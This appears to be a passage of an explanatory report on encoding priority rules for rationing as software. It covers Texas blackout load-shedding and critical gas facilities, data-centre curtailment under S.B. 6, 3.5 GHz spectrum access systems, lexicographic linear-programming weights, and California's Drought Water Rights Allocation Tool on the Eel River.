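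Oncor, one of the state's largest utilities, had 35 gas facilities on its protected list before the storm and added 168 more by the end of the week, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). But an Oncor official quoted in the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* put the actual number at 795. AEP Texas went from 11 to 171 and Texas-New Mexico Power from 2 to 177. Across the three companies, the total rose from 48 to 1,143.

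Utility officials said the gas companies had not told them which sites were critical, and the gas companies said nobody had asked. A state form may also have discouraged applications because its instructions excluded "field services", and the industry usually counts gas producers as field services. UT Austin's *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact* reports that 67 electricity meters in the fuel supply chain belonged to a voluntary ERCOT programme that cuts participants' power in an emergency.

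An agent that followed the lists perfectly would have cut off the same gas sites. TCEQ applied the wrong rule on the Brazos, but in the Texas blackout utilities could apply the right rule and still cut off a critical site, because nobody had recorded it as critical. A developer could have caught some of these errors by comparing the databases, since the meter of a site that supplies fuel to a power station should not also appear on a list of customers who have agreed to be cut.

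The effect of the missing entries is hard to determine. FERC and NERC attribute 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production to loss of power, though they also give a figure of 21.5 percent. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58 percent. The storm brought down power lines, and the investigators could not separate the resulting outages from the ones that utilities ordered. They found that 60 percent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had failed or reduced output before the first ordered cut.

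The faulty lists probably made the blackout worse, but they did not start it. The inquiry found that frozen equipment at power stations caused 44.2 percent of generator outages and reductions across Texas and neighbouring states, while gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent. These figures make it doubtful that disruptions would have been minor if the gas supply had stayed on, as James Cisarik, who chaired the Texas Energy Reliability Council, told legislators.

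### Ranking the critical users

In June 2021 the Texas legislature told the state's electricity and gas regulators to write rules for designating critical gas facilities. Only facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. Without this condition, a feeder could be spared from outages to power a well that then freezes and produces no fuel.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas then suggested a priority order for these gas facilities in its *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies*. The first tier begins with pipelines that feed gas-fired power stations, including the stations that would restart the grid after a total blackout, and also covers wells that produce at least 5 million cubic feet a day. Smaller wells and processing plants fall into the second tier, and wells that produce under 250,000 cubic feet a day fall into the third.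 Supporting equipment, such as the disposal wells that take a gas well's salt water, belongs to the same tier as the facility it serves.

A program could sort gas sites by these tiers, but they do not specify whether a large pipeline comes before a hospital. Each utility must prioritise critical gas facilities, but it has discretion to choose among them and other critical loads. It must consider the commission's guidance but need not follow it. Someone at the utility would therefore have to make that choice and write it down before an agent could apply it. The commission also warns that critical status does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply.

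Protecting more gas sites also leaves fewer feeders to share the outages. FERC and NERC therefore define critical gas loads narrowly, as those whose loss would reduce the fuel reaching power stations. This assumes that the protected sites will keep enough generation running to reduce the total power cut, which is plausible for a major pipeline but much less so for a small well.

### Data centres

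In 2025, Texas enacted separate rules for very large customers, many of them data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* creates three ways to reduce their demand.

The utility must have a protocol and any necessary equipment for cutting off customers during load shedding if they connect at transmission voltage (the high voltage that carries power over long distances) after 31 December 2025. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the shutdown.

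A separate power covers new or expanded sites that have backup generators able to supply at least half of their demand. The sites must be at least 75 MW, unless the commission sets a lower threshold. Once ERCOT has used all available market services except those that respond to frequency, it may have the utility require such a customer either to run its generators or to reduce its load. The order does not excuse the customer from emissions limits, so an agent could not assume that every backup generator could legally run.

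The Act also directs ERCOT to pay large customers who volunteer to reduce their electricity use. These customers must receive at least 24 hours' notice, and those that already cut their use when prices rise cannot take part.

None of these provisions requires a utility to cut data centres before homes. The first requires utilities to be able to cut new large customers during load shedding, but does not set their place in the order. The second can apply to a data centre before ERCOT orders general outages, but its use is optional (ERCOT "may" use it). A programmer who encoded the Act as "data centres first" would add a priority rule that the legislature did not enact.

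The Act reduces the feeder problem. A utility can disconnect a data centre that has its own transmission connection without cutting power to the hospital or homes nearby, and one such cut can replace several neighbourhood outages. In the earlier example, a 15 MW cut to a large data centre would have kept all three feeders on.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas spent much of 2026 implementing the Act. In April, the Texas Register (2026) published the commission's rule for large customers that share a site with an existing power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study each arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

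In July the commission decided the first case. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the order established that the neighbouring generator's capacity does not limit how much load the data centre may have to cut. A 300 MW data centre beside a 200 MW generator, for example, would have to be able to cut all 300 MW. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the data centre must be able to cut its load within 30 minutes, and that a breaker will physically disconnect it if necessary. The data centre cannot collect payments for demand reductions tied to the arrangement.

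The commission was more lenient about new connections. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and extended deadlines for new sites to start drawing power. Those standards determine who may connect to the grid, much as water permits determine who may draw from a river, but not who loses power in a shortage.

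### How software shares the 3.5 GHz band

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service covers frequencies from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz. The top tier consists of incumbents, including federal radar, certain satellite ground stations and, for a transitional period, some older wireless networks. Holders of priority access licences come next. Each licence gives the holder a 10 megahertz channel in one county for ten years. A county can have up to seven licences, and one company can hold up to four of them. The bottom tier, general authorised access, is open to anyone eligible with approved equipment. Its users can use any part of the band that the higher tiers are not using.

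Spectrum access systems apply this order automatically. Suppose a warehouse near a naval port wants to run a private network in the bottom tier, while a phone company holds a priority licence in the same county.

The warehouse first registers its base station. It supplies the antenna's location to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with its height, serial number, contact details and the tier it wants. If any of these details change, the station generally has to update them within 60 seconds. The access system checks that regulators have certified the type of equipment. Phones and other devices on the network can transmit only while they receive an authorisation signal from a registered base station.

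The system then looks for a channel and sets a maximum power. It calculates a protected area around each of the phone company's active stations. Inside that area, the combined signal from other users of the channel must average no more than −80 dBm, or one hundred-millionth of a milliwatt, across 10 megahertz. The warehouse can use the phone company's channel outside the area as long as the combined signal inside it stays within that limit. If a priority station does not contact the system for seven days, the system stops counting it as in use and removes its protected area until it reconnects. Texas water rights can also lapse through disuse, but far more slowly.

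When a navy ship turns on its radar, a network of sensors detects the signal and alerts the access system. Private organisations run the sensors, so the navy does not have to announce where its ships are. The sensor network must not store information about ship movements.

The system now has 300 seconds to confirm that each affected station has stopped or moved to an unoccupied frequency. A base station must carry out an instruction within 60 seconds, and the devices connected to it must follow the station's instructions within 10 seconds. If the station takes the full 60 seconds, the system has 240 seconds for everything else.

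One radar signal can displace users whose frequencies are far from the ship's. The system may move the phone company to another channel, and if the warehouse is using that channel, the warehouse has to leave it. The warehouse may then find another frequency or stop transmitting. Each step follows the order of priority, so no priority inversion occurs.

The system has a strict duty to clear the channel for the navy, but regulators set no deadline for letting users such as the warehouse back on. It may authorise transmissions again once they are consistent with the sensors' information about federal use.

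Even here the law leaves some conflicts to people. Bottom-tier users have no right to protection from one another, so if the warehouse and a neighbouring hotel interfere with each other, the software has no legal ranking to apply. Operators of higher-power equipment must try to cooperate and find a technical solution. The president can also order users off the band, and the administrators of the access systems must then tell them to stop as soon as technically possible.

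The eCFR requires administrators to keep most records for at least 60 months and to confirm on request that stations have moved or shut down. Regulators also test each access system before they approve it.

### Emergency calls on mobile networks

Standards from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network specifications, give each connection a priority level from 1 (highest) to 15. Two other settings determine whether a connection can take capacity from a lower-priority one and whether it can lose capacity to a higher-priority one. Priority alone puts a firefighter at the front of the queue for the next free capacity, while pre-emption frees capacity immediately by dropping or degrading someone else's connection. FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, offers both. Members of the public who dial 911 are not FirstNet users, so operators also have to keep responders' traffic from displacing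 those calls.

### Why spectrum was easier to automate

A spectrum access system enforces three main tiers. The rules leave some hard choices to bottom-tier users, so the system does not have to decide whether a hospital's network matters more than a hotel's. The Scott River rules have nine priority groups plus exceptions, and Texas utilities have to choose among hospitals, water plants and gas pipelines without a fixed ranking.

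The system also controls registered devices individually. It has each station's location and status and can send that station an instruction. Texas utilities, by contrast, lacked reliable records of their critical customers and could often control power to those customers only by switching a whole feeder. River regulators usually depend on users to stop their own pumps.

A measurable trigger also helps, but it is not enough. Grid frequency is at least as easy to measure as a radar signal, and relays act on it in half a second. But the relays cannot distinguish a hospital from a house, so they enforce the legal order only if engineers have chosen the circuits correctly. The trigger is harder to determine on a river because officials have to forecast supply and rule out futile calls.

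Developers and utilities could reproduce many of these conditions elsewhere by building better registers, installing more switches and fitting meters to pumps. Large data centres in Texas already nearly meet them, since the utility can identify each one and cut its power separately.

The rules have much less control over what a mistaken cut does to people. If a sensor mistakes noise for radar, a warehouse may lose its network for a while or change channel, so the system can suspend access first and check later. If a program wrongly cuts power to a home in freezing weather, or water to an orchard in August, restoring the supply may come too late to prevent harm.

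## How can a strict order of priority be written as mathematics?

A strict order of priority forbids leaving a senior class short to benefit a junior one. If the law ranks a farm above a factory, a program may not leave the farm one unit short to give the factory a thousand. Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. To compare two plans, the program lists each class's shortage from most senior to most junior, finds the first class where the lists differ, and chooses the plan that leaves that class less short.

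In the earlier example of a river with 60 units, allocating by seniority leaves the farm, the factory and the homes short by 0, 0 and 40 units. A plan that leaves them short by 1, 0 and 39 is worse, because the farm's shortfall is compared first and is larger.

Programmers have two standard ways to find the best plan in this sense with a linear program. They can solve the problem repeatedly, one class after another, or solve it once with a penalty weight for each class. The commercial solver CPLEX offers both, according to AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization*.

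### One class at a time

Let *x* stand for a complete plan and *X* for the set of plans that respect the river's physical limits and the users' demands. Let *s*ₖ(*x*) be the total shortage of class *k*, with class 1 the most senior. The sequential method starts with the problem

minimise *s*₁(*x*) over all *x* in *X*.

Call the result *z*₁. The program adds it as a limit and turns to the next class:

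minimise *s*₂(*x*) over all *x* in *X* with *s*₁(*x*) ≤ *z*₁.

For any later class *k*, the problem is to

minimise *s*ₖ(*x*) over all *x* in *X* with *s*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *z*ⱼ for every class *j* senior to *k*.

On the 60-unit river, the farm's smallest possible shortage is 0, so the program requires it to stay at 0. The factory's smallest shortage is then also 0. The two have taken all the water, so the homes' smallest shortage is 40.

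The added limit has to keep the senior class's shortage from rising but leave the program free to change how it supplies that class. Suppose a senior city can draw its 20 units from either of two rivers, and a junior farm can reach only the eastern one. If the solver supplies the city from the east and the program freezes that choice, the farm needlessly goes without water. If the program only requires the city's shortage to stay at zero, a later stage can move the city to the western river. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier, 2022) describes the same fault in software that schedules airline pilots by seniority. Several schedules can suit a senior pilot equally well, and an early method that fixed one of them could give junior pilots unnecessarily bad schedules.

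Solvers also round their numbers, so a limit set exactly at the computed optimum can make the next stage impossible to solve. A small tolerance avoids this. In FICO's solver documentation page *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, each earlier result may be worse than its best value by a fixed amount or a percentage. The solver will use this slack to improve later results. With a tolerance of 1 unit per class, the 60-unit river yields 29 units for the farm, 29 for the factory and 2 for the homes, although strict seniority gives the homes nothing. The tolerance should therefore be much smaller than anything a meter could measure, and a programmer with hundreds of classes should check the tolerances' total.

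The sequential method can also be slow, because under strict seniority almost every right has its own priority class. In Tweet (2016), *Water Right Curtailment Analysis for California's Sacramento River*, one solve for 2,989 appropriative rights took 2.5 minutes. At that pace, solving a separate stage for each right would take about five days.

### All classes at once

The weighted method solves a single problem:

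minimise *w*₁*s*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ(*x*) over all *x* in *X*.

Here *m* is the number of classes, and the weights fall from *w*₁ to *w*ₘ. The earlier program, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the farm, factory and homes, is an example. The hard part is finding weights large enough that no gain for juniors can outweigh an avoidable shortage for a senior.

A cautious programmer can make each user's weight exceed everything that all the juniors could gain together. For allocations in whole units, *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) gives the formula:

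weight = 1 + the sum, over all junior users, of (weight × largest possible allocation).

The homes, which want 40 units, get a weight of 1. The factory, which wants 30, gets 1 + 40 = 41, and the farm gets 1 + 40 + (41 × 30) = 1,271. One unit for the farm counts for more than everything the factory and homes could receive, which has a weighted total of 1,270.

Another method gives class *k* the weight *M*^(*m*−*k*), where *m* is the number of classes and *M* is a large number. The order of priority holds if scores are whole numbers and *M* is larger than any class's possible score. With *M* = 41 and twenty classes, the top weight is about 4 × 10³⁰.

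Much smaller weights often work in practice. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) reports that powers of 2 gave the correct order on the test problems that the solver finished in time. This suggests that such weights may work on similar problems, but it doesn't guarantee the correct order on a different river or in a drier year.

### How a senior can lose with the largest weight

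Israel and Lund (1999), in *Priority Preserving Unit Penalties in Network Flow Modeling*, give an example in which the senior user has by far the largest weight but gets no water. Ten units enter a river, and each of five users wants 10. The senior would divert water at the top and return none. Juniors 1 and 2 come next, and both use water without removing it from the river, as a fishery does. The water then either goes to junior 3, who diverts it, or flows on to junior 4, who also uses it in the stream.

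The senior's weight is 80 and junior 4's is 10. The published figures imply a weight of 40 for junior 1 and a combined weight of 50 for juniors 2 and 3.

| Penalty for shortage | Senior takes the water | Water stays in the river for juniors 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0 | 800 |
| Junior 1 | 400 | 0 |
| Juniors 2 and 3 | 500 | 0 |
| Junior 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

The program chooses the lower total and gives the senior no water. Each unit left in the river serves three juniors in turn, and their weights add up to 90, more than the senior's 80. The senior's weight therefore has to exceed 90. At 91, giving the senior no water would bring the total to 1,010, so the program would serve the senior.

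Return flow lowers the weight needed to protect the senior. Suppose 30 percent of the senior's diversion returns to the river just below junior 1. If the senior takes its 10 units, junior 1 still loses all 10, at a cost of 400. But 3 units now reach juniors 2 and 3, so each is only 7 short, at a combined cost of 350. Junior 4's 100 brings the total to 850. Giving the senior no water still costs 900, so the weight of 80 that failed before is now sufficient, as is any weight above 75.

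Israel and Lund generalise this reasoning in a set of rules. The first four cover users who take water directly from the flow. In these rules, *P* is a user's weight and *a* is the fraction of the user's diverted water that returns to the river.

- **Rule 1** applies to a senior with no return flow and juniors downstream. *P*(senior) must exceed the sum of the junior weights along any single path the water could take.
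- **Rule 2** applies if the senior has return flow. *P*(senior) must exceed (1 − *a*) × the sum of the weights of juniors below the return point, plus the full weights of juniors between the diversion and the return point. The programmer again uses the path with the largest total.
- **Rule 3** applies to a senior downstream of a junior who has return flow. *P*(senior) must exceed *P*(junior) ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the junior's return fraction.
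- **Rule 4** applies to a senior with juniors on both sides. *P*(senior) must exceed the larger of the values from Rules 2 and 3.

In the example, Rule 2 gives (0.7 × 50) + 40 = 75.

Rule 3 matters most when the junior consumes very little. If a factory upstream returns 90 percent of the water it takes, the program has to cut the factory's diversion by 10 units to give the senior one more, because the other nine would have returned to the river anyway. The senior's weight must therefore be more than ten times the factory's. The required weight grows without limit as the return fraction approaches one. At exactly one, the factory doesn't reduce the senior's supply, so there is no conflict, and the Scott River order exempts this case.

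Tweet shows how easily rank numbers fail this test. His four-user example gives the users weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the simple ranking that the Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool originally used. One unit of water enters, and user 2 is upstream of user 1 and returns 70 percent of the water it takes. The lawful plan gives the whole unit to user 1 and has a penalty of 5.80. The program instead chooses a plan with a penalty of 4.06, in which user 2 takes the unit and user 1 gets only the 0.7 that returns. A simplified form of Israel and Lund's rules changes the weights to 11.83, 3.25, 2.25 and 1. The lawful plan then has the lower penalty, about 6.28 compared with about 6.64.

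A program that plans several months at once can count the same stored water in every month. If it plans twelve months and a junior storage target has a weight of 5, a unit that stays in the reservoir all year avoids a penalty of 60. A senior user who needs that unit in the first month must then have a weight above 60. Israel and Lund therefore multiply the storage weight by the number of periods. Solving one month at a time avoids this multiplication, but the program then cannot save water for a later month unless it has a storage target.

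### When simple ranks are enough

In all these failures, the juniors lose more than one unit of use for each unit the senior gains. If the exchange is always one for one, any positive weights work as long as a senior's is larger than a junior's. Tweet notes that the difference can be marginal without return flows. This is because of the shape of the river.

Suppose each unit of water serves only one user, and tributaries join on their way to the sea without ever splitting. At any point *k* on the river, the users above that point cannot together take more than the water available there:

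total allocation above *k* ≤ supply at *k*.

These limits are nested, because everyone above an upstream point is also above every point further down.

A plan may leave a senior short even though cuts to juniors alone could give it more. There is a first point downstream of the senior where the users above have taken all the available water. Some junior above that point must be receiving water, or no cut to juniors could help. Moving a small amount from that junior to the senior doesn't change the total taken above that point or any point further down, so those limits still hold. The limits between the senior and that point also hold, because they had room to spare.

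The senior's shortage has fallen by as much as the junior's has risen. The senior has the larger weight, so the total penalty is lower and the original plan was not optimal. If no point downstream is at its limit, the program can give the senior more water. On such a river, weights of 3, 2 and 1 therefore work as well as 1,271, 41 and 1.

The nested limits also prevent useless cuts. In another of Tweet's examples, a senior on a tributary wants 11 units, but only 1 unit flows there. A junior on the main river wants 10, and 11 units reach the mouth. If officials compared supply and demand only at the mouth, they would cut off the junior to satisfy the senior, and 10 units would flow past unused. A program with a separate limit for the tributary gives the senior 1 unit and the junior 10.

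Additional rules can disrupt the one-for-one exchange. A minimum flow for fish does not do this if the programmer subtracts it from the supply at that point. If the programmer instead enters the fish as a junior instream user with a weight, Rule 1 applies again. However, Israel and Lund point out that a fixed minimum may be impossible to satisfy in an extreme drought, in which case the solver returns no answer.

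Pro rata sharing can also require a larger weight for the senior. Suppose three juniors with equal demands must all take the same percentage cut, but only one of them is on the senior's tributary. To free one unit for the senior, the program must take one unit from each junior, so the senior's weight must be more than three times each junior's, even without return flow.

### Letting a program choose the weights

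On a large river these conditions interact, and choosing weights by trial and error becomes slow. Israel and Lund instead use a separate linear program that minimises the gap between the highest and lowest weights while satisfying all the rules. For six uses on the Truckee and Carson rivers in California and Nevada, it produced weights of 972, 428, 240, 101, 100 and 100.

Ferreira (2007), in *Deriving Unit Cost Coefficients for Linear Programming-Driven Priority-Based Simulations*, automated the derivation of the weights. Her program reads which points on the river connect, each user's priority, and how much water each user returns and where. It then writes the inequalities the weights must satisfy and passes them to a solver. For a river with two reservoirs and five diversions, it wrote 63 inequalities, all but 16 of them redundant, and the weights ranged from 1 to 17.5. Ferreira tested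 the weights in CalSim, California's water-planning software, with an inflow that rose each month, and the software met the demands in the correct order.

A program with the correct priority order can still give water to a low-ranked user while higher-ranked users get none. In one of Ferreira's networks, the lowest-ranked of five users returns half its water to an upstream reservoir that ranks second. The top user takes 10 units and returns 5. The program sends those 5 to the lowest-ranked user, because 2.5 of them then reach the reservoir. The users ranked third and fourth get nothing. *Unit Penalty Setting for Linear Programming Based Priority Simulation Models* (2008) describes similar cases, in which lower priorities receive water and intermediate ones do not.

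The allocation follows the lexicographic order, since no effect on the third user can justify a larger shortage for the second, but to the third user it would look like a priority inversion. Ferreira doubts that operators would carry it out and thinks they would probably route the water through the junior's works without letting the junior consume any. Whether a junior may divert water because a senior will benefit is a legal question that someone has to answer before the program runs.

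Ferreira also tested weights on a simplified model of California's two largest water projects, which move water from reservoirs in the north to users south of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. Rules cap exports at a share of the water that flows into the Delta, 35 percent in some months. Delivering one more unit to the south can therefore require releasing nearly three units from the north, nearly two of which flow out to sea.

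The state's water department gave southern users weights of about 1,250 and northern storage, apart from a protected minimum, weights below 100. Negative weights penalized letting surplus water escape. When Ferreira removed the negative weights, the program drew down the northern reservoirs to supply the south and lost a great deal of water through the Delta. Her generator produced weights of about 420 for southern users and up to 400 for northern storage. When she removed the negative weights from that set, the program kept more water in the north.

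Southern users ranked above most northern storage, so a strict order called for roughly what the department's program did, although Ferreira attributes the poor result to badly scaled weights. Under her narrower weights, supplying one unit to the south was worth 420, which could not justify releasing three stored units worth up to 400 each. Her version therefore conserved more water, but only by allowing a trade that the ranking forbids. A programmer who sees a sensible result from a weighted program should check whether it follows the legal order or is only a reasonable compromise.

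### Very large weights and ties

Enormous weights don't reliably solve these problems, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Suppose the farm's weight is 10¹⁵ and the homes' weight is 1. If the farm is unavoidably 30 units short, its penalty is 3 × 10¹⁶. If the homes are one unit short, adding their penalty of 1 leaves the stored total unchanged. The weights still protect the farm, but the solver can't reliably allocate that last unit to the homes.

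Tellache and colleagues report that earlier researchers had rejected weights for scheduling realistic numbers of pilots because of this lack of precision. Their method adapts the solver's standard procedure to compare whole lists of objectives in order of seniority, so it needs neither weights nor a separate optimisation for each pilot's schedule. It solved most of the realistic Air France cases, with up to 100 pilots, in about an hour.

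Ties cause a different problem, because when two users with the same weight compete for the same water, every division between them has the same total penalty. Israel and Lund found that the solver's choice can depend on the order of users in the input file. Two offices with the same data and the same law could therefore issue different cuts. In one of Ferreira's tests, two users of equal rank each wanted 10,000 acre-feet. When 18,000 acre-feet entered the river, one user received its full 10,000 and the other received 3,000.

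If the law requires pro rata sharing, the equal-fraction limit from the three-user example removes the tie. Ferreira instead divides each demand into slices and serves one slice from each user in turn. With four slices, the two users in her test received 6,000 and 5,000 acre-feet, and more slices would bring the amounts closer.

Users of equal rank can need different weights. In that network, Ferreira's program gave one user a weight of 22.5 and the other 44.5, because half of the water delivered to the first user returned to the river and could serve the second. Once the program counted this return flow, a unit delivered to either user avoided the same total penalty of 45.

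Israel and Lund use very small extra weights to settle some choices, such as which reservoir should hold surplus water. This method suits decisions that the law leaves to the operator, but not the division of water between users with equal legal claims, because even a tiny difference in weight can send all the disputed water to one of them.

### Why finite weights can work at all

Using weights for a lexicographic order seems contradictory, because if quantities can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula can give every plan a single score that always agrees with the order. If such a score existed, then for each possible delivery to the farm, a plan that gives the factory one unit would have to score higher than a plan that gives it nothing, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different farm deliveries could not overlap, because any increase for the farm outranks anything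 the factory receives. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction of whole numbers. But all such fractions can fit in a single numbered list, whereas the possible farm deliveries are too numerous for any list, so the score cannot exist.

A linear program needs to find only the best plan for one problem, which is easier than ranking every pair of plans correctly. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, worked out finite weights that let the program find this plan. The weights depend on the supply and demand figures, however, so a programmer might have to recalculate them whenever the river falls.

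Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, removed that dependence. They give class *k* the weight *N*^(*m*−*k*) and prove that the order holds for every supply and demand if

*N* ≥ 3 × Δ × *C*.

The formula assumes that all the coefficients in the limits and objectives are whole numbers, which a programmer can arrange by rescaling. *C* is the largest sum of coefficients, ignoring minus signs, in any one class's objective. Δ is the largest determinant, ignoring sign, of any square block in the table of coefficients in the limits. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table by a standard formula.

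The proof relies on the set of possible plans having flat sides. The program can improve any plan that is not the best by moving in one of a finite number of directions. Along that direction, the most senior class whose shortage changes gains at least one unit, and each class junior to it loses at most *N*/3 units. With weights in powers of *N*, the weighted losses add up to at most half of the senior class's weighted gain.

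In the 60-unit example, Δ and *C* are both 1, so *N* can be 3 and the weights are 9, 3 and 1. They remain valid if the river falls to 20 units or the homes' demand doubles. But because the formula has to work for every linear program, it can give much larger weights than a particular problem needs. With 35 separate users on a river without return flows, it gives a top weight of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which is around the limit of ordinary computer precision. By the nested-limits argument, weights from 35 down to 1 would be enough.

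Finite weights identify the best plan, but their totals can rank two other plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan gives the farm 30 units, the factory 10 and the homes 20, and another gives them 29, 30 and 1. The first is better under the legal order because the farm gets everything it is due. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, however, the first plan's penalty is 60 and the second's is 42. An official who chose the lower total would take a unit from the farm, the most senior user. The same problem arises when a controller learns by comparing imperfect plans, which is why lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate. To rank the plans correctly, the official has to compare shortages class by class, starting with the farm.

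## What happened when California water law was written as a linear program?

The Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool (DWRAT) expresses California's mixed system of water-right priorities as two linear programs. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed it with money from the State Water Board late in the 2012–16 drought. The Board did not use the tool in that drought but wrote it into an emergency regulation in 2021. The legal logic fits into a few lines of algebra, and most of the trouble has come from estimating how much water there is and who will take it.

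DWRAT divides a river into sub-basins and estimates the flow at the outlet of each. The first linear program divides this water among riparian owners, and the second allocates what remains to appropriators in date order. A few very old appropriations can outrank riparian rights, and Lord and colleagues suggest setting aside water for these before running the first program.

### Equal shares for riparian owners

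Every riparian user in the same sub-basin receives the same fraction of normal use. If *u*ᵢ is the normal use of user *i* and *P*ₖ is the fraction for sub-basin *k*, the user's allocation is

*A*ᵢ = *P*ₖ × *u*ᵢ, with *P*ₖ between 0 and 1.

The program also applies the nested supply limits described earlier, with two deductions from the flow:

total allocation above outlet *k* ≤ *v*ₖ − *e*ₖ − *b*ₖ.

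Here *v*ₖ is the natural flow, *e*ₖ is the flow reserved for the environment, and *b*ₖ is a safety margin called the buffer.

A single fraction would work for the whole river if water could reach every user. Because water does not flow uphill, users on a dry tributary may have to accept a smaller fraction than users on the main river. The program has to allow that difference but no others.

One rule stops upstream users from receiving a larger fraction than users downstream. If sub-basin *j* is upstream of *k*, then *P*ⱼ ≤ *P*ₖ. Any upstream user with a larger fraction could leave some water in the river to even out the shares. The rule assumes that the river grows as it flows, so a programmer would have to change it where the river loses water to the ground or evaporation.

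The objective guards against the opposite unfairness, in which downstream users do better than they need to:

minimise α × (sum of *w*ₖ*P*ₖ over all sub-basins) − (sum of all allocations).

The second part rewards water deliveries. The first part penalizes high fractions, and the penalty is larger downstream because *w*ₖ is the number of sub-basins that drain through outlet *k* divided by the number in the whole river. The constant α keeps the penalty so small that withholding water to avoid it never improves the solution.

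Lord and colleagues tested the program on an invented river with eight sub-basins, A to H. A and B flow into C, C and D flow into E, E flows into F, and F and G flow into H. Each sub-basin adds 7 units of water, of which 5.6 are available to users, so the river can supply 44.8 units. Eleven riparian users want 77 units in total.

| Sub-basins | Demand | Allocation | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 5.6 | 31 percent |
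| B to F | 42 | 28 | 67 percent |
| G | 9 | 5.6 | 62 percent |
| H | 8 | 5.6 | 70 percent |

The users in A take all the water they can reach and still get only 31 percent. The user in B could get 70 percent from local water, but the program allows 67 percent so that everyone from B to F has the same share. Without the penalty on downstream fractions, the program could instead have given the user in H all 8 units and cut B to F to 61 percent, because that plan also delivers 44.8 units and satisfies every limit.

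The published rule for choosing α can fail because it depends on the unit of measurement. The rule keeps α below the smallest ratio of *w*ₖ to the total demand above outlet *k*, which is about 0.007 in the example and safe. But suppose a river has one sub-basin, with a weight of 1, and one user who wants half an acre-foot. The rule then permits any α below 2. If the programmer picks 1, serving the user in full adds 1 to the total and subtracts only 0.5, so the program delivers nothing even when the river is full. Measuring the same demand in gallons removes the problem.

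Small demands like this are normal. On the Eel River, where the researchers first applied DWRAT, 158 riparian users wanted a combined 4.6 acre-feet a day. A lawyer would read the formula as a correct statement of equal sharing, so a programmer should also test that each extra unit of water delivered improves the score.

### Date order for appropriators

The second program uses the same limits, less the water that riparian users have already received. It minimises the weighted sum of shortages, and each appropriator's penalty weight equals the number of users minus that appropriator's rank. With eleven users, the most senior has a weight of 10 and the most junior 0.

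That zero weight is a mistake. Serving the most junior user adds nothing to the objective, so the program may leave that user without water even when some is unused and still report an optimal result. Adding 1 to every weight fixes this. Simple ranks can also fail when diverted water returns to the river, but DWRAT does not model return flow.

Lord and colleagues ran this program on the same invented river, now treating all eleven users as appropriators, ranked from A1 (most senior) to A11 (most junior). The program again allocated all 44.8 units. A1, A2, A6 and A7 received everything they wanted, A8 received 4.4 of 9 units, and A10 received nothing. The allocations to the other five users show how location and priority date interact.

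| User | Sub-basin | Wants | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | B | 8 | 5.6 |
| A4 | A | 8 | 5.6 |
| A5 | H | 8 | 8 |
| A9 | G | 9 | 3.2 |
| A11 | A | 10 | 0 |

A3 is 2.4 units short, while A5, who is junior, has a full supply. This is not a true priority inversion, because A3 already takes every unit available in its headwater sub-basin and A5 is at the bottom of the river. If officials cut A5 off, the water would stay in the channel far below A3's intake.

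A9's shortage has a different cause. Sub-basin G has 5.6 units available, and A9 could use all of them, but the program allows it only 3.2. The other 2.4 flow down to A5, a senior user who needs them on top of the 5.6 units that enter in H. Checking these results by sorting users by date would wrongly flag A3, because that method ignores whether the junior's water could have reached the senior.

### The Eel River on 30 June 2014

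The Eel River runs through a thinly populated part of California's north coast. On 30 June 2014, the State Water Board ordered all holders of post-1914 rights on the Eel's main stem, North Fork and Van Duzen tributary to stop diverting water, except for health and safety and for uses that consume no water. Lord and colleagues ran DWRAT for the same day.

They took natural-flow estimates at three gauges and used a statistical model to scale them to the other sub-basins. For demand, they averaged the monthly use that right holders reported for 2010 to 2013. Of the basin's 683 rights, 264 had no demand that day.

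| Type of right | Active rights | Demand, acre-feet a day | Curtailed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparian | 158 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Appropriative, before 1914 | 25 | 228.0 | 6 |
| Appropriative, after 1914 | 236 | 39.5 | 74 |
| All | 419 | 272.2 | 126 |

This report uses 74 where the preprint and the thesis behind it, Lord (2015), *Water rights curtailments for drought in California*, give 120, which appears to be an error. The figure of 74 matches both the stated total of 126 and the stated 31 percent of active post-1914 rights, while 120 would give a total of 172 and a share of 51 percent.

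The model and the state curtailed different water users. The state's order applied to all post-1914 users on the named reaches and exempted riparian and pre-1914 users. The model gave many downstream post-1914 users a full supply and cut some senior users upstream, where it calculated that no water was available. The counts are not quite comparable, because the model classes anyone who receives less than a full supply as curtailed, including a riparian owner with 95 percent of normal use.

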